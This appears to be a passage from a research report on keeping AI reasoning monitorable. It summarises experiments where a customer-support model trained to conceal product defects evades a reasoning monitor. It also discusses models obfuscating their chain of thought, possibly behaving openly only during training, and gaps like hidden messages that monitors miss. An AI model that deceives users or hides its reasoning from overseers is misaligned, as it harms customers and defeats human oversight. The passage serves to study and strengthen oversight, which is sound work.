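Another test used a customer-support model that had learned from artificial documents to conceal product defects. It had then learned from further documents that a monitor was reading its reasoning and might have it shut down. Before the training, the model denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the training, it denied them in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

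The gains were smaller when an ordinary attempt to save money had reduced monitorability. The team rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for shorter reasoning, and its average monitorability on a set of science questions, as scored by another model, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

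The method also made undamaged models easier to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The accuracy of a probe on the activations rose from 71.4% to 80.2%, so the probe was more accurate than the text monitor before and after. Both improved, so companies with white-box access should probably use the text monitor and the probe together.

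The reasoning often grew longer, which costs money. With the looser limit on changes, the uncompressed 120-billion-parameter model went from 71 to 115 sentences per science question. The share of its chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, too small a difference to rule out chance.

All the obfuscation in these tests was planted. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would carry over to stronger agents with problems that weren't planted, or survive later training. They did test for the risk that the training might teach a model to control what its reasoning shows. On the science questions, they found no meaningful rise in this control after adjusting for length.

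### Should developers train on the reasoning at all?

*Loss of Oversight* advises developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that these remain an independent check. Training a model to look transparent seems to go against this advice. Anwar and colleagues would reply that their reward never specifies what a monitor looks for. This does differ from rewarding a monitor's verdict, but a developer that trained this way would still need other evidence, such as activations, to check that the training had worked.

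Avoiding training on the reasoning doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so the training indirectly rewards it. Two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

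*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compared three methods that are more direct. One trains the model on examples prepared in advance from its own reasoning, another trains it on reasoning it produces during training, and the third rewards it according to a monitor's judgement. All three generally raised measured monitorability, but the size of the increase depended on the method and on which model was paired with which monitor. The paper's two measures, which bound the true detection rate from above and below, sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. A developer that reports a single score from a single monitor could therefore misrepresent the effect of its training.

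Many of the experts behind *Loss of Oversight* thought that training for oversight could become central with enough effort. They disagreed about whether its effects would last in deployment, since a capable model might behave openly only during training.

### Which part of the gap does each measure close?

The gap can come from missing tools, time, keys or knowledge, records, or reasoning ability. The measures overlap less than they might seem to.

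| Measure | What it supplies | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Records, and through them a way around missing tools, time and keys | Unwritten reasoning, and anything too hard for the monitor to judge |
| Rules for unreadable files | Time for someone with tools or keys to look | Hidden messages in readable text |
| Rewriting | Knowledge of a code, if the rewrite reveals it | Compressed and encrypted files |
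| Reading activations | Some knowledge of codes and some record of unwritten reasoning | What a tool did to the data |
| Training for monitorability | A fuller written record of the model's reasoning | What a tool did to the data, and codes the model already had |

Logs and rules deal with computation in tools, and a company can introduce them without new research or the developer's help. They would have been enough for the three copies of the depot report. Measures that work on the model itself address the computation inside it, which has grown fastest. The evidence for these measures comes from simple ciphers and planted faults, and a company that rents its agent has to rely on the developer to implement them.

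Even with these measures, a weak monitor can't judge the weather correction. But if the log is complete, the company can give a statistician the method, the data and the 19 samples the agent discarded.
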